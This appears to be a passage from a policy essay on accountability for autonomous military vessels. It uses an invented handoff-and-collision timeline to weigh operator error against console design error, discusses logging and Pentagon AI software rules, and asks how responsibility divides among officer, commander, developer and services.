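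Suppose the shore console's log shows that it granted control at 14:05:10, while the airborne console's log shows a command at 14:05:08. The airborne controller seems to have sent the command before taking over. But if the airborne clock was three seconds slow, the command came one second after the grant. The consoles should compare clocks at every handoff and number their messages, so that investigators can work out the order even when the clocks disagree.

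The Pentagon already requires software developers to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Directive 3000.09 requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit, but doesn't list what a log must contain.

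### Operator error or design error

Here is an invented record of the patrol's vessel hitting the boat:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:05:00 | The shore operator offers the vessel to the warship |
| 14:05:06 | The warship's officer accepts |
| 14:05:07 | The vessel starts obeying the warship, but its confirmation never arrives |
| 14:05:08 | The warship's display still reads "pending"; the shore operator turns to other work |
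| 14:06:10 | The vessel turns towards the boat, and an alarm sounds on the warship |
| 14:06:54 | The vessel hits the boat |

The officer accepted control, heard an alarm and did nothing for 44 seconds, and only the display entry would show investigators that the officer had good reason to think the shore operator was still steering. The console misled the officer, which is a design error. The shore operator also made a mistake by leaving before the officer had confirmed control, but the system made that mistake easy by letting the operator release the vessel without that confirmation.

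Investigators can check their judgment by showing the same displays to ten other trained crews in a simulator. If eight also wait, retraining one officer won't fix much. If nine take over within 20 seconds, operator error is more likely, though investigators should still ask how long the officer had been on watch. The acceptance tests are also evidence. If testers dropped the confirmation message and saw the display stick at "pending", someone knew about the fault and let the vessel sail.

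One cause need not exclude the other. At Nogales and aboard the Vincennes, both the people and their displays contributed.

### Who is responsible

A complete record can show what happened but still leave open who is responsible for it. The department's principles for AI make its personnel responsible for its development, deployment and use. Commanders remain responsible for what they delegate. Under the September software instruction, developers are "fully accountable" for AI-generated code. All three rules could apply to the collision, but none divides the responsibility among the officer, the commander and the programmer.

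The commander's case is difficult because it depends on what the commander could have learned from testing. If a test report had warned that confirmations could go missing, the commander should have to defend the choice to use the vessel anyway. If nobody had tested for this, or the report was too secret for the commander to read, blame seems to belong with whoever approved the vessel for use. The commander would still be accountable, but punishing the commander would do little to prevent another collision.

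Responsibility is even harder to assign when the handoff crosses services. The Air Force and the Navy might each find that their own officer or operator followed that service's procedure. Both could be right if no one had written a procedure for the handoff between them. The joint force commander, who had authority over both, would then be partly responsible for the failure. The patrol order should therefore name one officer to approve the joint procedure and its tests, and require both services to give their logs to a single inquiry.
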